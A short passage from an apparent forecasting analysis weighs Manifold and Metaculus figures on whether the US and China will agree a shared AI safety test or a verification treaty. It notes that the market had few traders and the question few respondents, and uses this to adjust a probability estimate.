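Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, offer almost no evidence yet. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25 per cent chance in April 2026 that the US and Chinese governments would commit to a shared safety test by the end of 2027. Nobody had traded on the question, so the figure doesn't reflect bettors' views. The automated system that wrote the question put the chance at 7 per cent.

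The Metaculus forecasts are the only ones here that come from a group of people and concern something close to a verified limit. They are a reason to raise the 3 per cent estimate a little, perhaps to 5, but no further, because only 22 people had answered the question by August 2025 and a treaty that monitors AI without limiting it could satisfy the question's wording.
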